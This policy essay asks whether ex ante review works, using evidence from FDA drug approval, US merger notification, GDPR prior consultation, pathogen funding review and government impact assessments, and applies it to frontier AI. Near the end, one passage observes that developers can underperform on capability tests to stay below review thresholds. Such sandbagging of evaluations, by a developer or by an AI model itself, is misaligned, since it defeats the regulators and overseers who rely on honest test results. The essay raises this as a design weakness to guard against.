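# Does regulatory approval before deployment work? The record, and what it implies for frontier AI

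## What approval before deployment is, and how to tell whether it works

In ex ante review, a public authority, or someone following its rules, examines a product or system before anyone puts it to use. A drug company may not sell a new medicine in the United States until the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approves it. Large companies must notify the competition authorities and wait before merging. An organisation in the European Union that plans a high-risk use of personal data must first write down the risks and how it will address them. Most regulated industries also face ex post regulation, which applies afterwards through inspections, recalls, fines and lawsuits.

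Since 2023, proposals to extend such review to frontier models, the general-purpose AI models at or near the highest capability of their time, have renewed interest in the subject. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, told a US Senate hearing that he would create an agency that "licenses any effort above a certain scale of capabilities", and several scholars have called for an "FDA for AI". The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the technology industry, sees an advantage in placing the burden on companies to vet their systems before release, but also warns of "check-box certification". Such box-ticking, in which a firm completes the paperwork without changing the project, is the standard complaint about advance review, and in some regimes the complaint is fair.

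### From notification to approval

Two questions distinguish the forms of review better than their names do: who has to prove something, and what happens if the authority never answers? The table lists the forms roughly from weakest to strongest.

| Form | What the deployer does | Who must prove what | If the authority stays silent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notification | Reports the plan, often with a fixed waiting period | The authority must show that the plan is unlawful or harmful | The project goes ahead |
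| Impact assessment | Writes a document on the system, its risks and the measures against them | The deployer must justify the project on paper, often only to itself | The project goes ahead; in many cases no authority ever sees the document |
| Consultation | Sends the plan to the authority for advice | The deployer must explain the risks and safeguards; the authority must find grounds to object | The project can usually go ahead once the time for a reply runs out |
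| Third-party certification | Obtains a certificate from an accredited outside body | The deployer must show the certifier that the product meets a standard | Nothing changes: the certificate decides |
| Licence of the firm | Shows that it is fit to carry on the activity | The firm, when it applies and at renewal | An unlicensed firm stays out; a licensed one can often launch new products without asking |
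| Approval of the product | Submits evidence about one particular product | The deployer, for every product | Deployment stays illegal |

The best-known duty to consult is in Article 36 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's data protection law. It applies when an assessment shows a high risk that the deployer has not reduced. The last column matters most when an authority is short of staff, because a backlog lets projects through under a notification rule but holds up all of them, good and bad, under an approval rule.

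The ranking is only rough, since a competition authority that reads every notification and goes to court can be a bigger obstacle than an approving body that approves every application. In the strongest form, which Carpenter and Ezell (2024) call approval regulation in *An FDA for AI?*, a regulator requires a firm to run tests before it takes some further step, such as releasing a product, and then uses the test data to decide whether the firm may take all or part of that step. Approval regulation needs both the required tests and the regulator's decision. The EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to assess them against standards before deployment, which is a condition of entry but falls short of this definition. A US executive order of 2023, since revoked, required developers to report certain test results but gave the government no veto based on them. *Approval Regulation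 for Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Carpenter, 2024) notes that even the FDA regulates food largely through inspection, and combines required tests with a veto only for drugs and the riskier medical devices.

### Three ways review can reduce harm

Approval works most visibly by stopping a bad project or changing it. Kidney dialysis in the United States provides unusually clear evidence of this. *How to Get Away with Merger* (Wollmann, 2026) compares takeovers that companies had to report in advance with takeovers too small to report, all subject to the same law on harmful mergers. Takeovers between 1996 and 2017 involved about 4,000 dialysis facilities, and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), a federal competition authority, prevented around 300 of them from changing owners. The FTC forced a sale of facilities in close to 90% of the reportable deals that would have left a local market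 highly concentrated. The rate was near zero for exempt deals, even those that created a local monopoly.

Review also works by deterrence. A company that expects a refusal may drop or redesign its project before any official hears of it. *The deterrent effect of competition authorities' work* (2017), by the British Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), cites surveys in which companies abandoned between 4% and 18% of mergers because they expected the authorities to object, and restructured a further 2% to 15%. The CMA calls these figures old and imprecise, and they rest on what people told interviewers.

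Deterrence screens out some bad projects better than others, and it can also discourage good ones. *Regulatory Errors with Endogenous Agendas* (Carpenter and Ting, 2007) presents a formal model in which a firm knows more about its product than the regulator does, the regulator has a higher standard than the firm, and the firm pays for every experiment and application. In this model, the worst products drop out because applying is not worth the expense. Products that fall just short of the standard are harder to catch, because their owners can keep experimenting until the record looks good enough, and the regulator can rarely tell them apart from products that deserve approval. The literature review in the CMA's *Wider Benefits of Competition Policy and Enforcement* (2023) includes studies in which merger control deterred some deals that would have helped competition, although the CMA judged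 this loss small compared with the gain.

Finally, review forces firms to produce evidence. A regulator with a veto usually wants more proof than the firm would, so the firm tests more, and in the way the regulator specifies. Carpenter and Ezell add that a drug company depends on a stream of future approvals, which gives it a reason to behave well with the regulator today. They also say that the system's main cost is the required experiments, and that the official decision adds little. According to BIO (2021), the US biotechnology industry's association, a drug that entered its first human trials between 2011 and 2020 had a 7.9% chance of eventual approval. Most drugs that fail do so during testing, before the FDA decides whether to approve them. Some would have been dropped even without an FDA, since few companies want to keep paying for a drug that plainly doesn't work.

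### Two kinds of error, and who gets blamed

A reviewer can go wrong in two directions. A false approval lets through a deployment that the reviewer should have stopped or changed. A false refusal stops or delays one whose benefits exceed its harms. (Statisticians' terms for these, in drug regulation, are Type I and Type II errors.)

Carpenter and Ting give a notorious example of each. Merck withdrew its arthritis drug Vioxx in September 2004, after a trial showed a doubling of heart attacks and strokes. An FDA epidemiologist attributed between 27,000 and 55,000 deaths to its use in place of similar drugs. The example of delay is beta-blockers, heart drugs that reached American patients late. One critic estimated that the delay of a single drug, alprenolol, caused more than 10,000 deaths a year. The Vioxx estimate was controversial, but it concerned a known product with known users. No rigorous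 statistics supported the alprenolol estimate, and Carpenter and Ting knew of no attempt to replicate it.

That difference largely explains why reviewers fear false approvals more. People harmed by a bad drug can identify the drug and the official who approved it, but a patient who dies for lack of an unapproved drug generally does not know that it existed. *Why the FDA Has an Incentive to Delay*, an essay by critics of the agency, adds that false refusals do not correct themselves. A bad drug on the market leads to injury reports that expose the mistake, while a good drug kept off the market produces no such evidence. Patient groups for particular diseases do campaign for faster approval, so the imbalance is probably worst where the people who would benefit are scattered or do not yet know that they would.

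This kind of caution has drawbacks, and how serious they are depends on the case. FEE, a free-market foundation, quotes a study of the usual statistical standard for drug trials, which accepts a 2.5% risk of approving a useless treatment. For advanced pancreatic cancer, which kills nearly everyone who has it within five years, the study found that the best level of risk to accept was 27.9%. For prostate cancer, it found the FDA slightly too lenient.

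### A simple model

A short formula shows how these pieces fit together. It compares review with a world in which everyone deploys freely:

net value = N × [p·r·s·H − (1 − p)·f·B − d − c]

- N is the number of deployments that people plan.
- p is the share of them that are dangerous.
- r is the share of dangerous ones that reach the reviewer.
- s is the share of those that the reviewer stops or fixes.
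- H is the net harm that each dangerous deployment would do.
- f is the share of harmless deployments that the reviewer refuses.
- B is the value of each harmless deployment.
- d is the cost of delay per deployment.
- c is the cost of the review itself per deployment.

In an invented example, 4 of 100 deployments are dangerous (p = 0.04), each doing harm of 500. The reviewer stops or fixes half of the dangerous ones it sees (s = 0.5) and wrongly refuses 5% of the harmless ones (f = 0.05), each worth 20. Delay costs 2 per deployment and review costs 1.

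If every dangerous project comes forward (r = 1), the reviewer deals with two of the four and prevents harm of 1,000. False refusals cost 96, delay 200 and review 100, so the net value is +604. If only 30% of the dangerous projects come forward (r = 0.3) and the reviewer is just as competent, prevented harm drops to 300, the costs stay at 396, and the net value is −96. On these numbers, review breaks even when about 40% of the dangerous projects reach it. If all of them did, a reviewer who caught only one in five would just about cover the costs.

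The negative result depends on the assumption that dangerous firms avoid review while harmless ones comply. The formula builds this in by counting the costs of delay and review for all 100 deployments. If both groups skipped review at the same rate, costs and benefits would shrink together and the net value would be about +181. The result depends just as much on H. If H were 100 instead of 500, the net value would be negative even with full coverage, and H is the number people know least about for a new technology.

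Using "deploys freely" as the baseline also makes approval look better than it should, because courts and regulators can still act after deployment. Loseto, Henry and Ottaviani (2022), in *Regulation with Experimentation*, compare prior authorisation with liability and with withdrawal after bad news, and conclude that authorisation should be lenient wherever lawmakers use it.

The formula leaves out deterrence and the value of new evidence, and leaving out deterrence can be badly misleading. Suppose the owners of two of the four dangerous projects give up because they expect a refusal, which prevents harm of 1,000. If the reviewer then approves every application it receives, anyone who estimates s from those decisions will get zero and conclude that the review was a waste.

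### Why refusal rates are hard to read

Critics and defenders of a regime usually cite its refusal rate, which can be close to meaningless. Judges on the US Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, for example, must approve wiretaps for foreign intelligence before agents carry them out. The U.S. Department of Justice (2026) reported to Congress that the court approved all 250 final applications for electronic surveillance in 2025. The same letter also counts applications from the drafts that government lawyers must normally submit a week earlier, and includes physical searches. Of these 257 proposed applications, the court granted 157 as proposed, modified 82, denied 15 in part and denied three outright. The court therefore refused none of the applications in the first count, but changed or refused, at least in part, 39% of those in the second.

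The court's presiding judge had described the mechanism years before in his *October 11, 2013 letter to Ranking Member Grassley* (Walton, 2013). He explained that the approval rate of over 99% in press reports covered only final applications, and that the government changes or withholds many drafts, often after a signal that a judge would not approve them. Over three months, 24.4% of matters had involved substantive changes. This refutes the crudest version of the claim that the court is a rubber stamp, but it does not establish that the court prevents unjustified surveillance. Under the definitions of the Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts, a modification can be a shorter authorisation or a new reporting requirement, and Walton conceded that whether the court caused a given change can be a judgement call.

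Where no record of drafts exists, a low refusal rate can mean either that weak applications are dropped before a decision or that the regulator approves almost anything. An opinion piece in American Banker, *It's a myth that regulators rubber-stamp bank M&A*, argues that regulators approve nearly all bank mergers because banks know the standards and do not file hopeless cases, and because officials press weak applicants to withdraw. The CMA similarly reasons that a perfect merger authority would deter every harmful merger and so have no direct impact to report. This reasoning is sound, but an authority that approved every merger without reading the application would produce the same figures.

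High refusal rates can mislead too. *Randomizing Regulatory Approval for Diversification and Deterrence* (Manski 2013) models a reviewer who cannot tell good projects from bad and approves a fixed share at random. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that an application costs 1, and that a good project is worth 7 to its owner and a bad one 2. With an even chance of approval, the owner of a bad project expects to gain 1, which only covers the cost, and does not apply. The owner of a good project expects 3.5 and applies. The reviewer then refuses half of all applications, and every refusal is a false refusal because only good projects apply, but no bad project goes ahead. The result depends on Manski's assumption that socially bad projects are also worth less to their owners. Where the most harmful projects are the most profitable, a tougher reviewer deters the less harmful ones first.

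A better test is what firms do when review disappears. In 2001 Congress raised the size threshold for reporting mergers from $15 million to $50 million. Wollmann's *Stealth Consolidation* (2019) found that investigations of the newly exempt deals fell almost to zero and that mergers between competitors rose sharply. Review had evidently been deterring some mergers. But Wollmann's data could not show whether the deterred mergers would have been harmful, as Truth on the Market's *New Paper Reveals “Stealth” Consolidation But Competitive Effects Remain Hidden* (2019) pointed out.

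The dialysis research provides some of the missing evidence. After takeovers that were exempt from reporting and greatly increased local concentration, patients' survival rate fell by two percentage points from 86%, and their hospitalisation rate rose by four points from 64%. Wollmann estimates that requiring every dialysis merger to be reported would have produced about $2.1 billion in benefits and cost the agencies an extra $10 million. Those estimates come from a model and exclude companies' compliance costs, so they deserve less trust than the patient data. All of this evidence also comes from one industry, in which competition is local and the government sets most prices. Few regimes allow such a clean comparison. The CMA notes that, even for merger control, nearly all comparable economies have a competition authority of some kind, so there is hardly anywhere to observe what happens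 without one.

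## Which projects reach the reviewer

In the invented example above, review broke even only if about 40% of the dangerous projects were submitted. Whether they are depends on the trigger, the rule for which projects must go to the reviewer. Under the GDPR, deployers largely decide for themselves whether their projects meet it. As a result, the Dutch data protection authority sees only a handful of risky projects in advance, though it receives tens of thousands of data breach reports a year.

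### The route through Articles 35 and 36

Under Article 35, organisations first judge for themselves whether a planned use of personal data is likely to create a high risk to people's rights and freedoms. The law names three high-risk uses: automated evaluation that leads to decisions with legal or similarly serious effects, large-scale use of sensitive data such as health records, and large-scale monitoring of public places. Each country's supervisory authority, the independent public body that enforces data protection law, publishes a list of others.

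An organisation whose plan meets the test must write a data protection impact assessment (DPIA) before the processing starts. The DPIA has to describe the processing and its purpose, explain why it is necessary and proportionate, assess the risks to the people concerned, and set out measures against those risks. If the organisation has a data protection officer, it must ask for the officer's advice. It has to send the DPIA to the authority only if Article 36 applies.

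Article 36 makes consultation depend on residual risk, the risk that remains once the deployer's safeguards are in place, but its wording is odd. *Regulation (EU) 2016/679 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2016), the GDPR, requires consultation where a DPIA shows a "high risk in the absence of measures taken by the controller" (the deployer). Read literally, this covers every high-risk project, however good its safeguards, because it describes the risk without them.

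Authorities read them more narrowly, and the law's preamble supports this reading. According to the Irish Data Protection Commission's *Prior Consultation*, a deployer must consult when it cannot deal with the risks through safeguards. The Polish authority, in a reply quoted in *The requests for prior consultation* (Osiej and Czarnecki, 2020), says the duty arises only in the exceptional case where the deployer believes that no reasonable measure would deal with the risks, given the available technology and its cost. This narrow reading keeps authorities from receiving more DPIAs than they can handle, but it also lets the deployer decide whether its own project goes to the reviewer.

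A deployer that does consult sends the authority the DPIA and describes the project's purposes, methods, safeguards, and division of responsibilities. The authority has eight weeks to respond. It can add six weeks for a complex case if it says so within the first month, and it can pause the deadline while it waits for information. If it thinks the plan would break the law, for instance because the deployer has overlooked a risk, it must give written advice. It may also use its general powers under Article 58, which range from demanding information to banning the processing. Silence does not count as approval, and the authority can still step in later.

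### Why a deployer would rather not ask

Suppose a DPIA finds a high risk. If the deployer writes that encryption and staff training bring the risk down to an acceptable level, it can start at once. If it writes that the risk stays high, it waits two or three months and hands the authority a document that admits the problem. A deployer that weighs only its own costs will therefore consult when

D + a·L < q·F

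- D is the cost of waiting.
- a is the chance that the authority objects.
- L is what an objection would cost the deployer.
- q is the chance that the authority discovers a project that the deployer kept to itself.
- F is what the deployer loses in that case.

A Dutch case illustrates the size of F. During the pandemic, the police used camera cars in Rotterdam to enforce limits on gatherings without first writing a DPIA. The Dutch authority, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, fined them €50,000, and in 2024 a court cut the fine to €30,000, partly because the police had acted at the start of the outbreak. If the chance of discovery, q, were one in ten (an invented figure), the expected fine would be €3,000, and few organisations would delay a project by eight weeks to save that. F can be much larger, since the GDPR allows fines of up to €10 million or 2% of worldwide turnover for skipping a DPIA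 or a consultation, but if q is small, the expected fine is still only a small fraction of F.

Self-referral can fail even when everyone is honest. Residual risk has no unit of measurement, and the people who rate it often want the project to go ahead, so an honest optimist may well write the same DPIA as someone who deliberately understates the risk.

### How many requests arrive

In 2020 the Polish website GDPR.pl asked supervisory authorities in Europe how many requests for prior consultation they had received. The table shows the answers Osiej and Czarnecki published, next to the number of fines they reported for each country.

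| Country | Requests for prior consultation | Fines |
|---|---|---|
| Finland | 90 | 5 |
| Croatia | 35 | Not given |
| Sweden | 30 | Not given |
| United Kingdom | 10 | 3 |
| Latvia | 5 | 2 |
| Iceland | 5 | 2 |
| Germany | 1 | 26 |
| Poland | A few, none of which led to advice | 9 |

Osiej and Czarnecki report from their own practice that Polish managers often avoid consulting the regulator because they fear a fine. They also suspect that many organisations analyse risk too poorly to notice that they have a duty to consult, and that the detail the procedure requires deters others.

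The first request for prior consultation in Poland, made in October 2018, failed because of a faulty power of attorney and missing documents. The authority later received a few more letters headed "request for prior consultation", but found that they contained ordinary questions about data protection law.

The figures on fines only weakly support the fear theory. Finland and Germany fit it, but Germany is a far larger country with more organisations to fine, and Osiej and Czarnecki concede that they have too little data to establish a cause. Adjusting for population also changes how the countries compare. Iceland's five requests come to about 14 per million inhabitants, close to Finland's 16, compared with about three per million in Sweden.

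The survey also covers only the authorities that answered, and they may not all have counted the same thing. Poland's total would have been higher if its authority had counted letters by their headings, and the survey does not show whether Finland's 90 requests were checked in a similar way. Puljak et al. (2023) had the same problems when they surveyed European authorities about their workload. Only 13 of 30 replied, Slovenia's said it lacked the resources to supply the data, and some kept no count of requests for opinions or guidance. A ranking of countries based on this evidence would be unreliable. Loose counting is less likely to explain the low totals, because it would mostly raise them.

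The Dutch data protection authority, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, counted 13 prior consultations in 2019, eight in 2020, three in 2023 and five in 2024. Of the eight in 2020, it declined to take up two after looking at their substance, applicants withdrew three, and it gave advice on three. In *Gegevensbescherming*, a review of Dutch data protection law, Barkhuysen, Bastiaans and colleagues (2025) call three in a year rather few and write that prior consultation has not really got off the ground.

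Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens handled five prior consultations in 2024, compared with 37,839 reports of data breaches, 5,313 of which came from a single cyberattack on a data processor. A closer comparison is with another form of advance review by the same authority, the permits Dutch organisations need to share data about crimes with one another, as when shops circulate a blacklist of shoplifters. The authority handled 833 of these permits and model protocols that year. Permits are easier to seek, since shops can apply in bulk using a standard protocol. It is also easier to tell when a permit is needed, because a shop knows whether it shares a blacklist. A deployer deciding whether to consult has to judge its own safeguards, and can nearly always persuade itself that they are good enough.

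Requests may be few because deployers reduce their risks so well that little remains to refer, as Article 36 intends. A count of requests cannot rule this out, but the Dutch authority, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, doubts it. In its 2020 annual report, it wrote that it regularly heard of risky processing and that requests lagged behind. It had the impression that organisations held back because they thought enforcement very unlikely. It also said it had no means to investigate further, which supports the organisations' view of enforcement.

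This explanation is compatible with the Polish one, even though Polish managers fear the authority and Dutch managers apparently do not. Polish managers worry about what happens if they ask, which depends on a and L, the chance of an objection and the loss it would cause. Dutch managers count on a low q if they keep quiet. Either reason is enough to keep a project away from the reviewer. Heavier fines alone could even make matters worse, if deployers came to see any contact with the authority as dangerous.

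A deployer that consults the authority gains some goodwill and useful advice, but no guarantee against enforcement. Article 36 provides only for written advice, and it lets the authority use its enforcement powers in response to a request, as Ireland's Data Protection Commission tells applicants. Osiej and Czarnecki therefore overstate the protection when they tell deployers that consulting removes the risk because the opinion would be "binding".

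### When everyone must notify

Europe had already tried the opposite design. The Data Protection Directive of 1995 required organisations to notify the data protection authority before almost any automated use of personal data, with exemptions that varied by country. A notification gave the organisation's name, the purpose of the use, the kinds of people and data involved, the recipients, any transfers abroad and a general description of security. The authority entered most of this in a public register. It was supposed to examine in advance only the operations that posed specific risks.

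In the previous section's formula, such a system pushes r, the share of dangerous projects that reach the reviewer, towards one. But s, the share of those that the reviewer stops or fixes, stays close to zero, because a form about a payroll database looks much like a form about a secret blacklist. Everyone also pays to file. When the European Commission proposed abolishing the duty in 2012, it estimated the cost to business at about €130 million a year.

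In recital 89 of the GDPR, EU lawmakers wrote that the general duty to notify authorities of personal data processing "did not in all cases contribute to improving the protection of personal data". They replaced it with procedures aimed at high-risk processing. Norway also gave up its licences for handling personal data, which had taken up much of its data protection authority's time.

The change solved the problem of volume, but Article 36 relies on organisations to refer their own projects. Notification at least gave the authority a list of who was doing what, so it could choose for itself where to look. Under the GDPR, organisations keep their own records of processing and show them to the authority on request, so the authority must first know whom to ask.

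### Pathogens: the funder decides

Research on dangerous pathogens is a harder test of self-referral, because the possible harm is enormous and the referring agency is public, with no profits to protect. In December 2017 the US Department of Health and Human Services adopted a framework, usually called P3CO, for research that could produce enhanced pathogens with pandemic potential. This ended a three-year pause in federal funding for some of these experiments.

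Under the framework, once a proposal has passed scientific review, the agency that wants to fund it, in practice mainly the National Institutes of Health (NIH), asks whether the work is "reasonably anticipated" to create, transfer or use such a pathogen. It refers only the proposals it thinks meet this test to a department committee, which weighs the risks and benefits and advises on funding. The framework covers only research that the department funds.

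The committee reviewed three projects in its first five years. Few laboratories do this kind of work, and the framework excludes surveillance and vaccine development, so few projects may have needed review. But the Government Accountability Office, which audits the executive branch for Congress, reported in January 2023 that the department had set no standard for what "reasonably anticipated" meant. Without a standard, outsiders cannot tell whether a decision not to send a project to the committee was correct or merely convenient.

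One notorious project that stayed outside the framework was a study of bat coronaviruses by the non-profit EcoHealth Alliance and the Wuhan Institute of Virology, funded by NIH. NIH wrote to Congress in October 2021 that it had judged the work to fall outside the framework because nobody had shown that these bat viruses infected humans. As a precaution, it had required EcoHealth to report immediately if a modified virus grew ten times better than the original. NIH said that EcoHealth had failed to report a relevant result promptly, which EcoHealth disputes. NIH also said that the viruses in the experiments were too distantly related to the one behind COVID-19 to have caused the pandemic. The case matters for the design of triggers because NIH had set a measurable threshold but still depended on the grantee to report crossing it.

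### Mergers: a number decides

American merger control leaves less to judgement, because whether companies must report a deal depends on its size, not on anyone's opinion of how harmful it is. Wollmann's 2019 study, described above, used the 2001 rise in the size threshold as a natural experiment. It compared newly exempt deals with larger deals that companies still had to report, before and after the change, and separated mergers between competitors from other mergers. A general slump in takeovers would have affected the larger deals too.

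That precaution was necessary because the dot-com boom ended at about the same time. The agencies counted 4,926 notifications in fiscal year 2000 and 1,187 in 2002, and the slump explains part of the drop. But it does not explain why investigations almost ceased for the newly exempt deals in particular, or why mergers between competitors rose among them.

The law on harmful mergers had not changed. The agencies could still investigate an exempt deal and sue to block or undo it, but they seldom did. Wollmann later found the same gap in enforcement between reportable and exempt deals in the dialysis industry. Evidently, giving regulators the power to act on unreported projects is a poor substitute for requiring reports. That is a reason to doubt that Article 58 will make up for the missing consultations under Article 36.

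Dialysis also shows the weakness of a size threshold. The threshold is based on the deal's price, but the harm depended on local competition. A clinic may be worth little to a national chain and still be the only one a patient can reach three times a week.

### What each trigger misses

| Trigger | Who or what decides | Example | What it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-referral | The deployer or funder judges its own project | Article 36 GDPR; P3CO | Projects whose owners are careless, optimistic or evasive |
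| List | Lawmakers or the authority name categories in advance | Dutch permits for sharing data about crimes | New kinds of project, and dangerous uses of ordinary ones |
| Size threshold | A number that outsiders can check | US merger notification | Small projects that do serious harm |
| Measured capability | The result of a test | EcoHealth's limit on viral growth | Abilities that the test does not cover or that appear after it |

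The simplest remedy for self-referral is a list of projects that must be reviewed, and the GDPR permits one. It allows national law to require prior authorisation for tasks in the public interest, including social protection and public health. Irish regulations can name kinds of processing for which consultation is compulsory. At the time of Puljak et al.'s survey, Italy had a separate procedure for opinions on medical research. But self-referral can return if the rules let providers exempt themselves from the list. The EU's AI Act lists high-risk uses of AI, such as screening job applicants, and then lets a provider conclude that its own system poses no significant risk.

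Size thresholds are easy to enforce but go out of date. Inflation lowers the real value of a threshold set in dollars. For AI, size is usually measured by the computation used in training. The AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations. As developers learn to get more from each operation, models below a fixed threshold become as capable as earlier models above it.

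Measured capability comes closest to what regulators worry about, and the US government uses a classified benchmark of it to decide which frontier models its pre-release review covers. But someone must run a good test before anyone knows whether the rule applies. If the developer runs it, a half-hearted effort to bring out the model's abilities can keep the model below the threshold, so the developer can in effect still decide whether to refer itself for review. If the government runs the test, it needs access to models that may turn out not to need review.

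Whatever triggers a referral, an authority can learn what it misses only by examining projects that nobody referred. Norway's authority, Datatilsynet, did this for schools in 2025. According to its *Årsrapport for 2025*, it wrote to 50 municipalities about the digital learning tools their pupils used, and visited four of them. It found hundreds of tools that the municipalities had not assessed well enough before using them. These projects went wrong long before anyone could have weighed the residual risk. In the same year, Datatilsynet received reports of employees who had recorded and transcribed online meetings with AI tools that their employers had never assessed or approved. Article 36 could not have brought those cases to the authority, because the organisations responsible for referring them did not know about them.

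## Whether impact assessments change projects or only document them

Few DPIAs reach a supervisory authority, so an assessment usually has to influence the project from inside the organisation that writes it. Drafting it may lead the project team to change the design, or a colleague with the power to stop the project may read it and object. Outsiders can add pressure if they can see the document. Most of the evidence comes from governments, because companies rarely publish their assessments.

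### What goes into an assessment, and when

The GDPR requires an impact assessment to cover at least the system, the case for it, the risks and the safeguards. In the United States, Congress required federal agencies in 2002 to write a privacy impact assessment (PIA) before developing or buying an information system that holds personal data. Guidance from the Office of Management and Budget, the White House budget office, tells agencies to identify threats to privacy, discuss alternatives and safeguards, and explain the final design. *Privacy Decisionmaking in Administrative Agencies* (Bamberger and Mulligan, 2008) reports that agencies must also state which choices they made "as a result of performing the PIA". This last requirement is useful because an agency can fill most of a form with stock phrases, but here it has to name a change or admit that there wasn't one.

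An assessment can change a project most before procurement, when the agency can still pick another technology or collect less data. Just before launch, the remaining options are mostly additions, such as encryption or tighter access rules. A renewal or major upgrade reopens some of the larger choices, now with evidence from real use, but by then people may depend on the system.

OMB's guidance originally timed the assessments well by requiring agencies to submit them with their budget requests. But OMB later encouraged agencies to publish the assessments only after their budgets were final, when public comments could change little except the details.

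### The same chip in two departments

Bamberger and Mulligan compare two departments that both planned to put radio frequency identification (RFID) chips in travel documents. Border officers can conveniently read these chips wirelessly from a distance, but so can anyone else with a reader.

The State Department wanted every new American passport to carry a chip that stored the printed details and a digital photograph. Its seven-paragraph privacy assessment did not mention RFID or name any risks. In the proposed rule of February 2005, the department rejected encryption because the chip would hold only what was already printed on the passport's data page. That reasoning left out "skimming", in which a stranger reads the chip without the holder's knowledge and may learn, for instance, that the holder is American. Officials had discussed skimming internally since January 2003, but they did not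 order tests for it until several months after finishing the assessment.

After public criticism, the department added shielding to the passport's cover, a code that locks the chip, and encrypted transmission, and the launch slipped by a year. The department never reconsidered whether to use a wireless chip.

The Department of Homeland Security planned to put RFID tags in the forms that foreign visitors carry, as part of a border system called US-VISIT. OMB's guidance did not require an assessment for data about foreigners, but the department wrote two, of eight and 33 pages, which described the flow of data and listed each threat with the measure against it. The tag would hold only a number linked to a database record, so anyone who skimmed it would learn no personal details. The department's chief privacy officer, Nuala O'Connor Kelly, met privacy and immigration groups, and their concerns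 influenced later assessments and the final design.

In February 2007 the department dropped the tags. Bamberger and Mulligan believe the assessments contributed greatly to this decision by exposing the programme to scrutiny. They may be right, but the department's stated reason was that the tags did not work. Government auditors had found that the technology could not establish that the person leaving the country was the one who had entered.

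### What made the difference

Both departments worked under the same law and the same guidance, and neither faced much pressure from Congress or the White House. Bamberger and Mulligan trace the difference to three conditions at Homeland Security:

- **A privacy chief with standing.** Kelly reported directly to the secretary and belonged to the senior leadership. She insisted that neither the department nor the White House could edit her office's privacy assessments, and she took her criticisms to Congress and the press. At the State Department, privacy was one task among many for the assistant secretary for administration, and that post later stood empty for more than a year.
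- **Specialists inside the projects.** Kelly hired lawyers, technologists and people with experience in industry, and placed privacy officers in the operating units, including US-VISIT itself.
- **Outside questioners.** An advisory committee of experts from business and universities met every quarter and called in officials to explain particular projects.

These conditions did not last. After Kelly resigned, the post stayed vacant for ten months, her successor had little background in privacy, and a new central policy office took over some of the privacy office's authority. But the assessments remained long. The Center for Democracy & Technology, a digital rights group, told the Senate that assessments at Homeland Security ran to 25 to 35 pages, compared with one or two for most of the State Department's (CDT 2008). Either the office had kept its earlier habits or its staff had learned to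 produce long documents.

Two cases cannot establish which of the three conditions mattered most, or whether any of them would work elsewhere. The comparison was also not the work of neutral observers, since Mulligan had co-written a critique of the passport, and the account of Homeland Security relies partly on an interview with Kelly. US-VISIT was also not typical of its department. In fiscal year 2006, Homeland Security had no compliant assessment for 76% of the systems that needed one, compared with 63% at the Department of Defense and 50% at the Environmental Protection Agency. The State Department reported assessments for 151% of its systems, apparently because it counted them differently. Ranked by compliance rate, it would have placed far above Homeland Security, even though its passport assessment was only seven paragraphs long.

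### Canada's questionnaire

Canada has tried to make assessments depend less on who writes them by using a scored questionnaire. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, which took effect in 2019, requires federal departments to complete an Algorithmic Impact Assessment and publish the result before putting an automated decision system into use. It covers software that makes or supports an administrative decision about a client, such as whether someone gets a work permit.

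The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* has 65 questions about risk, worth up to 169 points. Questions about data (55 points) and about the effects on people (52) carry the most weight. Another 41 questions, worth up to 77 points, ask about safeguards such as consultation, audit trails and ways to appeal. If a project earns at least 80% of the safeguard points, the tool takes 15% off its risk score. The result, as a percentage of the maximum, puts the project in one of four levels. The 2023 version of the directive attaches these duties to them, among others:

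| Level | Score | Expert review | Final decision | Approval to operate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I (little or no impact) | 0–25% | None | May be automatic | None |
| II (moderate) | 26–50% | At least one expert | May be automatic | None |
| III (high) | 51–75% | At least one expert | By a human | The department's deputy head |
| IV (very high) | 76–100% | At least two experts | By a human | Treasury Board, a cabinet committee |

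Only Level IV resembles an approval regime, because it is the only level that requires approval from someone outside the department. The expert reviewers don't have to be very independent, since under the directive they can be contractors or other government employees with the right expertise.

The scoring gives some teams a strong reason to change their projects. A hypothetical project with 90 risk points, or 53% of the maximum, falls in Level III. If it also has 62 safeguard points, it qualifies for the deduction, which lowers its score to 45% and moves it to Level II, where it needs no approval and the software may make the final decision. With 61 safeguard points, it gets no deduction and stays in Level III. A team one point short might add an audit trail that it would otherwise have skipped, or it might answer one question more generously, and the published score would be the same either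 way.

More strangely, a department that cannot answer a question is instructed to pick the option with the lowest score. This is strict for questions about safeguards, since an unknown safeguard earns no points, but it also gives unknown risks the lowest score. A department that has never looked into how its system might harm people can therefore end up with a lower score than one that has looked and found a problem.

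### Assessed systems and registered systems

*AI Governance on the Ground* (Kaye, 2024) counted 22 published assessments after more than five years of the directive, nearly half of them from the immigration department. Departments have since added others to the Open Government Portal, including one from the border agency in November 2024 and one on facial recognition for passports in August 2025.

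In November 2025 the government launched a public register of its AI systems. *Bureaucratic Silences* (Das, Tessono and colleagues, 2026) found 409 systems in it, from 42 departments and agencies. The 22 published assessments equal about 5% of that total, but this figure is unfair to the departments because not every system needed an assessment yet. The entries range from early research to tools in full use (Government of Canada, *Canada launches first register of AI uses in federal government*, 2025), and the directive exempts systems still in testing. It also exempts AI that plays no part in administrative decisions (Government of Canada, *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making*). Some older systems still had time to comply, because the deadline for existing systems is 24 June 2026, according to *SCITUS* (2026), a proposed framework for managing AI risk in Canada.

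Das and colleagues found that 86% of the registered systems were for internal use, which leaves about 57 others. That is also the wrong denominator, because a tool that only officials see can still sort visa applications and so need an assessment. The share of systems with a required assessment is unknown, and the register does not help anyone work it out because it has no links to the assessments.

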